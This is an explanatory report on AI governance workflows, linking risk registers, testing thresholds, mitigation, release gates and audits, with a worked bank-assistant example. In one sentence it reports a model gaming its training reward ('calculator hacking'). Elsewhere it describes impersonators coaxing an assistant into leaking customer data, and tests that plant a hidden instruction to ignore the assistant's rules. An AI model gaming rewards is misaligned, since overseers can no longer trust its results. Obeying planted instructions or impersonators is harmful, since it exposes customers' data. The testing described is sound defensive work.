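# AI governance workflows: linking risk mapping, testing, mitigation, deployment and auditing

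## The five stages and what each passes to the next

An AI governance workflow is the ordered set of stages, decisions and records an organisation uses to manage an AI system's risks, from the first idea to retirement. In most versions, people map the risks, test the system for them, reduce those that prove real, release the system under some controls, and later audit what they did. None of these activities is unique to AI. They form a workflow when each starts from the record of the one before. Testers test for the recorded risks, engineers work on what the testers found, and the manager who signs the release reads both the risk record and the test findings.

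The pattern comes from older industries. Makers of medical devices in the United States must keep a design history file, with a hazard analysis that they update as they find new risks. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a similar file for algorithms in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The division into five stages is a convenience. *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts much the same work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not present the actions under them as a fixed sequence.

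### The stages and their records

| Stage | Question to settle | Who usually does the work | Record for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mapping | What could go wrong, for whom, by what route? | Product team, with legal, security and subject experts | Risk register entry |
| Testing | How often does it go wrong, and when? | Engineers and specialist testers | Test plan and result |
| Mitigation | What would make it rarer or less harmful, and what risk remains? | Engineers and product team | Mitigation record |
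| Deployment | May the system go live, for whom, under what limits? | A senior manager decides; an operations team runs it | Release decision, then usage logs |
| Auditing | Did people do what the records describe, and was it enough? | Internal or outside auditors | Audit finding |

Risk mapping comes before any test. Raji and colleagues describe how, outside the heavily regulated industries, internal auditors tend to go through a process with the product team and ask at each step "what could go wrong". The answers go into a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, severity, tests and mitigations. Later stages cover only the risks in the register, so a risk that nobody entered goes untested, and the test results can look clean despite the gap.

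The tests are mostly evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A good plan sets a threshold in advance, meaning a result that triggers a stated action, such as adding safeguards or blocking the release. A team that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets. The record also has to identify what the team tested, because a chatbot with a new prompt counts as a different system for this purpose. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), test documents help an organisation explain later how it validated a feature if they name the model configuration, the prompt templates and the deployment environment.

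A mitigation is a change to the model, the product or its use that lowers the likelihood or severity of a risk. Raji and colleagues give the invented example of a photo booth whose camera fires when it detects a smile, and which works less well for some groups of people than for others. The engineers could retrain the model on more varied faces, or keep the model and make the smile trigger an option that is off by default. Either change would leave some risk, called residual risk, which someone has to accept or refuse. Raji and colleagues also invent a client that wants software to screen for child abuse, and think the team might stall or cancel that project. A mitigation record is of little use in deciding whether to accept the residual risk unless it includes a new test of the changed system.

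The deployment decision happens at a release gate, which a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Some organisations write the conditions as policy-as-code, rules that software can check automatically. Others ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Once the system passes the gate, deployment controls apply: access rules, filters, a means of stopping the system, and often a staged rollout, which *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) defines as deployment in steps with a safety validation before each expansion. Monitoring, the continuing observation of the system in use, also starts at this stage, and the logs it depends on are the main output passed to the next stage.

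In an audit, people who did not do the work examine whether a system or process meets stated criteria. They need an audit trail, which is a set of records that lets a later reader reconstruct who did what, including tests, decisions and changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists evidence such as numerical limits on acceptable risk, unredacted reports of adversarial testing, production logs, and the minutes of board discussions about AI risk. Internal auditors can get such material, but they share an interest with the people they examine, as Raji and colleagues concede. Outside auditors are more independent but often see only the model's outputs.

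### Why the stages form a loop

Tests before release take place in controlled settings, and an AI system can give different responses to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats observations after release as input to the earlier stages, where they should inform mitigations and the next round of tests. An alert from monitoring or a finding from an audit should lead to a new entry in the risk register or a change to the severity of an existing one.

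A system may need reassessment even when its model hasn't changed. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a design for checking requirements of the EU's AI Act in software, includes a rule that forces a reassessment when the system's text corpus drifts. The mildest signals set off an automated re-test within four hours, stronger ones add a manual review of the risks within 48 hours, and the appearance of a new capability calls for a full reassessment against the law. These deadlines are only proposed, and practice seems less settled. NIST gathered its material partly from three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant found it unclear what the plan is after someone detects an anomaly, or "what to do with that information". Even a well-detected anomaly leads to no action if the alert has no owner and no register entry to attach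 to.

### Developers and deployers

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, organises its workflow around a model. Its staff ask what the model could do in anyone's hands, and their main decision is whether to release it. A deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use whether or not it built the model, organises its workflow around that use. Its staff ask what a particular assistant, with its access to company data, might do to the company's customers. The two therefore have different ways to reduce risk. A developer can retrain the model, while a deployer that buys access can change the instructions, restrict the data the system can reach, filter the output, hand hard cases to a person, or switch to another model.

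Such a deployer has much less information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers know the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests, while outsiders often know none of this. The law closes only part of this gap. In the EU, companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model are entitled to high-level documentation and have to settle the rest by written agreement, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

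Another problem is that providers can change a model after a deployer has bought it. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on, among other things, whether they expose stable version identifiers, document changes publicly and link their published safety evaluations to the versions in service. Without this information, a deployer cannot be sure that the model it tested in March is the one its customers are using in June. OpenAI has acknowledged that the most informative evidence comes from real conversations, which are often available only to the lab that built the model.

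The developer, for its part, does not know how customers' products use its model unless the deployers watch and report back, a point Rao and colleagues take from earlier work on transparency. So neither side can write a complete risk register alone. The deployer can respond by testing the model as a closed box inside its own product, and testing again whenever the version changes or might have changed.

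### One risk in a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their cards and accounts. The bank buys access to a model and supplies the instructions and a tool that looks up customer records. It expects 100,000 conversations a day.

At the mapping stage, the team records the risk that the assistant might reveal one customer's data to another. It identifies two ways this could happen. A caller could impersonate another customer and persuade the assistant to open that person's account, or the bank's own software could mix up two sessions and return the wrong record. In the register, the team rates the risk as high severity and names the head of digital services as its owner.

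The test plan then has to define what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model produced gibberish in 6.10% of outputs, while another produced essentially none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. How the two compared depended on which of these counted as failures. The bank decides that revealing any fact about another customer counts as a failure, even confirming that a named person has an account. It also decides that the assistant may not go live if more than 0.1% of conversations contain a failure.

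In the first 1,000 test conversations, the assistant fails four times, each time with an impersonator. This 0.4% failure rate is too high to pass the gate. The engineers could add a stricter instruction, but they instead change the look-up tool to accept only the account of the logged-in customer, so the decision no longer depends on the model. The mitigation record links this change to the register entry and to a new test of another 1,000 conversations, in which there are no failures.

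### What a clean result allows

No failures in 1,000 tests sounds like a pass at 0.1%. It is not one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety monitors use it when a trial shows no cases of a side effect, because the drug may still carry that risk.

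For the bank, 3/1,000 is 0.3%. An assistant that leaked data in 0.3% of conversations would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty. At 100,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about 300 leaks daily. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to distinguish zero from 300.

| Failure-free tests | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures a day in 100,000 conversations |
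|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to about 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to about 1 |

The bank therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support its threshold. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, and a plan that allows one failure needs roughly 4,750 tests. The assistant's true failure rate also has to be well below the threshold for it to pass reliably. At a true rate of 0.03%, less than a third of what the bank allows, it would complete 3,000 tests without a failure only about 41% of the time.

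The arithmetic also suggests that the threshold is too high. A rate of 0.1% permits 100 leaks a day, which few banks would accept if the threshold were stated as a count. It would have been better to choose a tolerable number of leaks and calculate the rate from that, though the number of tests needed rises quickly as the rate falls. This is a reason to prefer mitigations like the restricted look-up tool, whose effect engineers can check by reading the code, over ones they can check only by testing.

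The mismatch in scale is general. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. To get more information from each test, its method estimates how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, where an ordinary test records only whether it did so once, and then extrapolates from the ten worst queries. Going from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is an impressive result, but still imprecise for a bank, which cares about the difference between 30 leaks a day and 300.

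### If the tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the conversations the assistant will really have.

The assumption that tests are independent is easy to violate. A team may reach 3,000 tests by running 300 prompts ten times each. If each prompt nearly always gives the same result, the bank has closer to 300 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, ten times the threshold. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites work in which standard errors that account for repeated prompts were more than three times as large as the usual ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures also cluster in systematic patterns, and proposes concentrating tests where failures are likely. This finds faults faster, but the raw share of tests that fail no longer estimates the failure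 rate in ordinary use.

It is harder to check how closely simulated conversations resemble real ones, and a larger sample does not improve the resemblance. The bank Nubank tests its card-support assistants in Brazil on synthetic customers before trying them on live ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) found that the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of the real conversations but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. The simulation still identified the best and worst of four released versions, though it reversed the order of the middle two. It is therefore useful for choosing between versions, which is how Nubank uses it, but a weak basis for estimating a failure rate.

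Nubank's simulator answers the assistant's look-ups with made-up results, so it doesn't test the bank's back-end software. If the invented bank tested in the same way, its 3,000 clean conversations would be some evidence about leaks to impersonators but none about leaks from mixed-up sessions. It would need to test for those leaks separately, on a copy of the real system filled with fictitious customers.

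Replaying real conversations makes a test more like actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of bad replies with those after release. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the forecast and actual rates agreed well (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and live environments, particularly in tools, and less to changes in what users asked. An error of that size would turn the bank's 100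 leaks a day into about 2,100.

### Release, logs and audit

Suppose the bank now has its 3,000 clean tests and a separate check of the back end. The manager at the release gate accepts the residual risk in writing and lets the assistant handle 1,000 conversations a day at first. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean about one leak a day, few enough for staff to investigate each one. The release decision names the model version, the tests it relies on, the condition for expanding the rollout and the person who can switch the assistant off.

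The monitoring software raises no alert for two weeks. How reassuring this is depends on how well the software detects leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends checking how thorough the search was whenever a count is zero. If the bank's monitor catches only half of all leaks, the upper limit on the true leak rate is twice what it would be if the monitor caught every leak.

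Then a customer complains that the assistant gave her new address to her former husband, with whom she still holds a joint account. The look-up tool worked as intended, since he had logged in and the account was also his. Nobody had mapped this route to disclosure, so nobody had tested it, and the 3,000 clean conversations did not cover it. The team reopens the register, adds an entry for joint accounts with its own tests and mitigation, and pauses the rollout.

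Six months later, the bank's internal auditors follow the original register entry through the records. They can match the register to the tests, the tests to the restricted look-up tool, and both to the signed release. But they find that the developer has since replaced the model version and that nobody at the bank repeated the tests. They send this finding back to the head of digital services with a date for the re-test, and the register entry is open again.

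The evidence on AI governance workflows is of several kinds. Published frameworks set out what organisations should do, and laws set out what they must do. An engineering prototype can show that a link between stages is technically possible, but only studies of working teams can establish whether people use such links. Company documents show what companies are willing to report about themselves. Failures in deployed systems can reveal which link failed, but usually not how often that link works. Outside auditors can compare the records with what people did, to the extent that their access allows.

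## Published frameworks for organising the work

Banks applied a similar sequence to their statistical models long before language models arrived, and their design is still the most fully worked out. General AI frameworks came later and are looser. They cover the same stages, but most don't explain how to turn a named risk into a test or a failed test into a mitigation.

### Bank model risk management

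Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold. For fifteen years the main US text on managing these models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies traced model risk to errors in a model and to people using a sound model for something it does not suit.

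The bank starts with an inventory of its models. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, and the dates of completed and planned validations. One party keeps the inventory for the whole bank, and a variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry. The bank then decides how closely to scrutinise each model, based mostly on how much damage a failure would do. Many banks sort their models into risk tiers for this purpose.

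Validation comes next, generally by people who neither built the model nor use it. The agencies reasoned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works in their favour. Validators review the model's design and the evidence behind it, check that it runs as intended, and compare its outputs with what happened. The agencies called this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge" and thought it depended on incentives, competence and the influence to get changes made.

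The link between validation and release is unusually strict. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight limits, until they are fixed. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix within the model's design, the bank should reject the model. Control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They may grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, but these should be subject to other controls, such as deadlines. If a lack of data prevents validation, the bank should record this, tell the model's users and senior managers, and add compensating controls.

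After release, the bank reviews each model at least once a year and validates any material change. It also studies overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. A bank with a chat assistant could study the conversations that staff take over in the same way. Internal auditors check that validation happened on time, that the inventory is complete and that someone is monitoring the limits on use. They report their findings to the board, but do not repeat the validation themselves.

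However, a model inventory is not a risk register. The invented bank's inventory would have listed the assistant but not the joint-account leak. Validators might have found the leak while examining the limits of the model's use, but nothing in the inventory would have pointed them to it.

### The 2026 successor

The two agencies, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), letter SR 26-2, keeps the inventory, validation, monitoring and audit but relaxes each of them. It drops the yearly review and lets the timing of validation vary with the model. Reviewers still need enough independence to stay objective, but the agencies give more weight to the rigour of validation than to where the validators sit in the organisation. A bank may use a model before validating it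 if the business need is urgent, with limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.

The new guidance gives a clearer basis for risk tiers. A model's inherent risk depends on its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its materiality depends on how much business relies on it and for what purpose. A bank considers both when rating the overall risk, so a complex model with low materiality may need only light monitoring.

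The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it. They can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, cites an earlier loosening, a 2025 notice that community banks need not validate models every year.

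The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes. It now covers only complex quantitative methods and excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The invented bank's assistant therefore falls outside the guidance. It may also have fallen outside the 2011 version, which, read literally, required a model to produce a quantitative output. But in 2011 the agencies also wanted a "rigorous control process" for more qualitative methods, whereas the 2026 footnote leaves the choice of controls to each bank's risk management.

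The OCC partly filled the gap in November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners. The title is the current administration's name for all AI. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may classify a use of AI by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it is not fully consistent with the April guidance, which excludes most rule-based software.

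The framework is a guide for examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. A US bank in late 2026 therefore has a detailed but optional workflow for its credit-scoring model and, for its chatbot, a list of issues an examiner may raise.

### An internal audit before launch

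Raji and colleagues designed their 2020 framework for companies that build their own AI products. Internal auditors work alongside the product team in five stages, and each stage produces documents for the next.

The first is scoping, in which the auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's stated principles apply to it, then look at similar systems elsewhere for signs of likely harm. They start from the product team's requirements document and write a social impact assessment and an ethical review of the use case.

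In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built which part of the system and who could be affected, largely through interviews. They produce a stakeholder map and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail, with the causes and effects of each. This analysis is the framework's closest equivalent to a risk register, and the auditors use it to decide what to test first.

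In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that the team should already have. Two of these are specific to machine learning. A datasheet describes how people collected a dataset and what it contains, and a model card describes a model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups. If any documents are missing, the auditors may have the team write them. A missing datasheet suggests that nobody examined the data closely before training.

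The auditors then test the system, partly by trying to make it fail, and rank each risk as high, medium or low by combining likelihood with severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the expectations they set during scoping. They agree a remediation plan with the engineers, write a summary report and assemble everything into the design history file. The decision whether to launch follows the audit, and someone then tracks the promised fixes.

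The design's chain of documents is its strength because it lets a later reader trace a concern from the impact assessment through the failure analysis and the test to the remediation plan. The design is weaker after launch because it has no counterpart to the banks' yearly review and no fixed event after which auditors must return to the failure analysis. Raji and colleagues illustrated it with invented products, so their paper shows what the documents would look like but not whether a real team would act on them.

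### Two general frameworks

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary, and any organisation can use it. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework has four functions, divided into 72 short statements of what an organisation should achieve. The Govern function covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies across the other three.

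The functions build on one another. By the end of Map, an organisation should know enough about a system's context and likely effects to make a first decision on whether to build it. Under Measure, it chooses metrics for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and records any risks that it will not or cannot measure. This record is easy to overlook, but it is useful because it stops managers from mistaking an untested risk for a small one. Under Manage, the organisation decides whether the system should go ahead, documents the residual risk and plans the monitoring. NIST leaves the organisation to choose the metrics, the thresholds and the person who can refuse a release.

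ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation assesses its AI risks and the possible effects of its systems on people. It then chooses controls, compares them with a list in the standard, and explains in a "statement of applicability" which ones it has included or left out. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains. The organisation repeats the assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

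ISO/IEC 42001 is clearer than the AI RMF about who accepts a risk and when to reassess it, but no more specific about tests. A certificate shows that an organisation has a working process for managing AI risks, but a certified company can still release a chatbot that leaks data if its process set a lax threshold.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, July 2026) still used the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar observe that the subdivisions of the NIST framework mostly describe activities rather than risks. A hospital or a bank can therefore adapt the framework, but a team can also carry out every activity without deciding what would count as a failure.

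### From a named risk to a test

For language-model features in regulated products, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* fills in much of this step. The author, Zhiyin Zhou, drew on published research and on experience with an assistant inside a clinical research platform. The framework has six categories of risk, each with its own kind of test:

| Risk | Main test |
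|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with answers that experts have approved |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant should refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security failures | Fictitious personal data planted in the system |
| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in a personal attribute |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of tests, repeated for each new version |
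| Deliberate attack or misuse | Attempts to break the system, with successes kept as future tests |

Zhou also assigns each risk to one of three parts of the product, which helps a team decide who should fix a failure. The parts are the filters on inputs and outputs, the component that builds the prompt and retrieves documents for the model, and the surrounding application, including its screens and logs.

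For the privacy test, the team plants made-up names and record numbers in realistic formats, then asks the assistant for summaries, lists or exact text. A script flags any planted value that appears where it should not. In further tests, the team gives the assistant a document containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules. The team also checks whether the logs expose personal data.

The invented bank could use this method almost unchanged to look for leaks to impersonators. The method would not have caught the joint-account leak unless someone had first marked a woman's address as off limits to her former husband.

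The team reruns the fixed set of tests after a new model version, a change to the prompts or retrieval method, or a major update to the documents. The bank's auditors found this step missing after the developer replaced the model. Zhou suggests scaling the effort to the change, with a full round of tests and attacks for a new model provider and only the relevant part of it for a small prompt edit.

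The framework sets no thresholds. Zhou asks organisations to write their own rules connecting results to actions such as blocking a release, and warns that without such rules "even well-designed tests may fail to influence practice". Leaving thresholds to organisations is probably right, since an error rate that is tolerable in a travel assistant would be unacceptable in a clinical one, but it gives the hardest decision to the team with the strongest interest in the system passing.

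### From a failed test to a mitigation

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* is the broadest attempt to collect the changes that might help when an AI system fails a test. Researchers mainly from MIT and the University of Queensland extracted 831 mitigations from 13 well-known documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic reports, a draft EU code of practice and a failed Californian bill. They sorted 815 of the mitigations into four categories with 23 subcategories. They had tried using language models for the extraction, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed items, so people did the final extraction.

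| Category | Mitigations | Share of all 831 | Most common subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |

All 13 documents cover risk management, and 12 cover testing and auditing. By contrast, the researchers found only eight mitigations about staged deployment, eight about conflicts of interest and nine about model alignment (methods for making a model follow human values and intentions).

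The researchers acknowledge that these counts are a poor guide to importance. Two documents, the NIST generative AI profile with 203 items and a British government paper with 170, account for 45% of the total. A document that splits one recommendation into five adds five to the count. The selection also leans towards the developers of the most capable models and leaves out measures for particular sectors such as banking.

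The researchers count any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk as a mitigation. This includes testing, auditing and risk management, which make up 30% of the collection. An engineer whose assistant has just failed a privacy test would find that much of the list is advice to test, audit and manage risks. The restricted look-up tool that solved the bank's problem belongs to the smallest category, technical measures.

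Seven of the 13 documents explicitly connect their mitigations to specific risks, two do so only through their wording, and four do not do so at all. The taxonomy sorts mitigations by kind of action, so a team cannot look up a risk such as "leaks customer data" and find a ranked list of remedies. The researchers call a map from mitigations to risks a critical next step. Even with that map, a team would not know which remedy works best, because the scan did not assess effectiveness, cost or how measures affect one another.

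### From a risk list to audit criteria

For an auditor, "privacy" is too vague to audit against, and a result such as "51% of trials" means little without a standard. Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, an AI auditing firm, describe the firm's method for linking the two. It distinguishes a risk from its mechanisms, the concrete ways the risk occurs. For each mechanism, the auditor runs one or more probes, procedures meant to trigger the failure, and calculates a metric from the results. Preset bands convert the metric into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines a grade from A to E.

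They demonstrate the chain on leaks of personal data. One mechanism is disclosure, in which a model reveals to one party what another has typed into it. The figures come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and are for a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't measure current models. When nothing in the prompt encouraged disclosure, the model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials. The rate rose to 51% after one example of a model disclosing such data, and to 84% after three. These rates fall in the bands for severities 1, 4 and 5, and the grade is an E.

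The mean of the three rates, 45%, would have hidden both the model's good behaviour under ordinary questions and its collapse under light pressure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade by the worst result and add a flag to show whether the problem is isolated or widespread.

The severity bands also differ by mechanism. The worst band starts at 60% of trials for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation, in which a model repeats personal data from its training, on the grounds that the people concerned do not know that their data is at risk. The bands grade how a model behaves under deliberate pressure, and both figures would be far too high as release thresholds for a bank with 100,000 conversations a day. The paper adds that in regulated settings a single leak may justify a higher severity whatever the rate.

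The chain also makes gaps visible. The taxonomy lists cross-customer contamination as another mechanism of the same risk, close to the fictional bank's concern about mixed-up sessions. Eticas had no test for it at the time of the demonstration, so the entry showed an empty slot. Readers of an ordinary report could easily have missed the omission.

Eticas's full taxonomy has 70 subcategories of risk and links to 18 outside frameworks, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. One data leakage test can therefore provide evidence for several frameworks. But Eticas has published only 32 of the subcategories and keeps nearly all of its severity bands private. Two auditors could use the same name for a risk but grade the same system differently, and a client could not easily find out why. Eticas also sells audits, so its account of how well the method works is not neutral.

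### How the frameworks join the stages

The table compares the frameworks by the records they pass on, the people who can stop a release and the events that reopen the assessment. It omits the mitigation taxonomy, which is a catalogue with no sequence of stages.

| Framework | Hand-over records | Who may block release | What reopens the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and OCC, SR 11-7 (replaced) | Model inventory, validation report, limits on use, audit findings | Control staff, who can restrict a model's use | Yearly review, material change, results outside set limits |
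| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Much the same, in a form each bank chooses | Each bank decides; reviewers need the standing to bring about change | Poor performance, new uses or changed conditions, on the bank's own timetable |
| Raji and colleagues | Impact assessment, failure analysis, model card, test results, remediation plan | The company, in a decision after the audit | No fixed trigger |
| NIST AI RMF | Mapped risks, metrics, list of unmeasured risks, residual risks | Whoever the organisation appoints | Monitoring and regular review |
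| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments, treatment plan, statement of applicability | Designated managers, who must approve the plan and accept the residual risk | Planned intervals and significant changes |
| *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* | Test sets and results, tied to a version | Whoever the organisation's rules name | New model, prompts or documents, which trigger new tests |
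| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Probe results, severities, grades | Nobody; the auditors only grade | No fixed trigger |

The 2011 bank guidance is the clearest about who can stop a release, but it no longer applies. Current frameworks that describe tests in more detail tend to specify less about who has authority. The risk-based test framework and the Eticas taxonomy give a team specific tests it can run right away. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a manager to approve the residual risk but doesn't specify which tests that manager should have seen. An organisation that wants both specific tests and a manager's approval has to combine frameworks, and must then decide for itself, for example, whether an E from the auditors blocks a release.

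### The case against frameworks, and the reply

All of these designs prescribe activities, but none shows that the activities reduce harm. Zhou concedes that no one has evaluated the test framework across several organisations, and would like to see studies of its effect on defects and incidents. Measuring effectiveness was outside the scope of the mitigation scan. The Eticas demonstration shows that its chain runs from start to finish, but not that audited systems leak less. Banks have used model risk management for fifteen years, yet the agencies justified the 2026 revision by "supervisory experience and industry feedback" and gave no figures on losses avoided or missed.

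Another objection, beyond the lack of data, is that frameworks cost money and take up the time of the few people who understand a system well. They can also reassure managers who would otherwise have looked more closely. A company might fill in every document that Raji and colleagues describe and launch the product regardless.

Defenders reply that frameworks do two more modest jobs that other safeguards depend on. The first is to supply a shared vocabulary. The mitigation researchers found that "red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, covers many different methods, with little agreement on who should carry it out. They cite an earlier survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice in the survey. A contract that requires red teaming or risk management is hard to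 enforce if the two sides mean different things by the term.

The second job is to assign responsibility to a named model owner, a validator with the authority to restrict use and a manager who signs for the residual risk. An auditor can question these people later. If nobody holds these roles, teams can keep passing a failed test result to one another until the launch date.

This reply persuasively explains why organisations adopt frameworks and makes a modest benefit plausible, but it does not answer the objection. A framework's design is not evidence of its effect, and a register that names who should act does not show that anyone did. The 2011 bank guidance contains a better test. The agencies wrote that validators could demonstrate their influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which a bank had appropriately changed its models, or its use of them, as a result of validation. An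 assessor could similarly ask any organisation that claims to follow one of these frameworks which releases it delayed, which features it altered and which projects it dropped because of its own test results.

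## What laws and government agreements require

The published frameworks are generally not legally binding. The EU's AI Act and a California statute require parts of the same workflow, and a voluntary White House accord covers other parts. None of these texts is evidence of what companies do in practice.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, or safety components of products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The invented bank's card assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that scores customers' creditworthiness would.

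Under Article 9 of the Act (European Commission online edition), the provider must start by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Before release, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses the thresholds itself, but it breaks the law if it sets them after seeing the results.

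Article 9 also ranks the measures. The provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer. The bank's restricted look-up tool is a design change, so it would rank above a warning to staff. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgement.

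The results go into a technical file, which Article 11 requires the provider to complete before release and keep up to date. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file includes the system's version, a description of the risk management system, changes over the system's life, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector can use the dates to check whether the tests came before the release. The file is for authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems before they go on the market.

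The system must also be able to log events automatically. Under Article 12, the logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system in operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant.

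Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release and throughout its life, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical file. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate any further risks found in these data. If the credit model started rejecting far more applicants from one age group after a change in the economy, the provider would have to assess this as a possible new risk, even if the model had passed every test before release.

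| Duty | Main output | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks, measures and test results | Technical file |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Technical file, including the monitoring plan | Authorities and notified bodies |
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records of events | Provider's monitoring and deployers' own monitoring |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Data on performance in use | Risk evaluation under Article 9 |
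| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures and assigned responsibilities | Staff who carry out the other duties |

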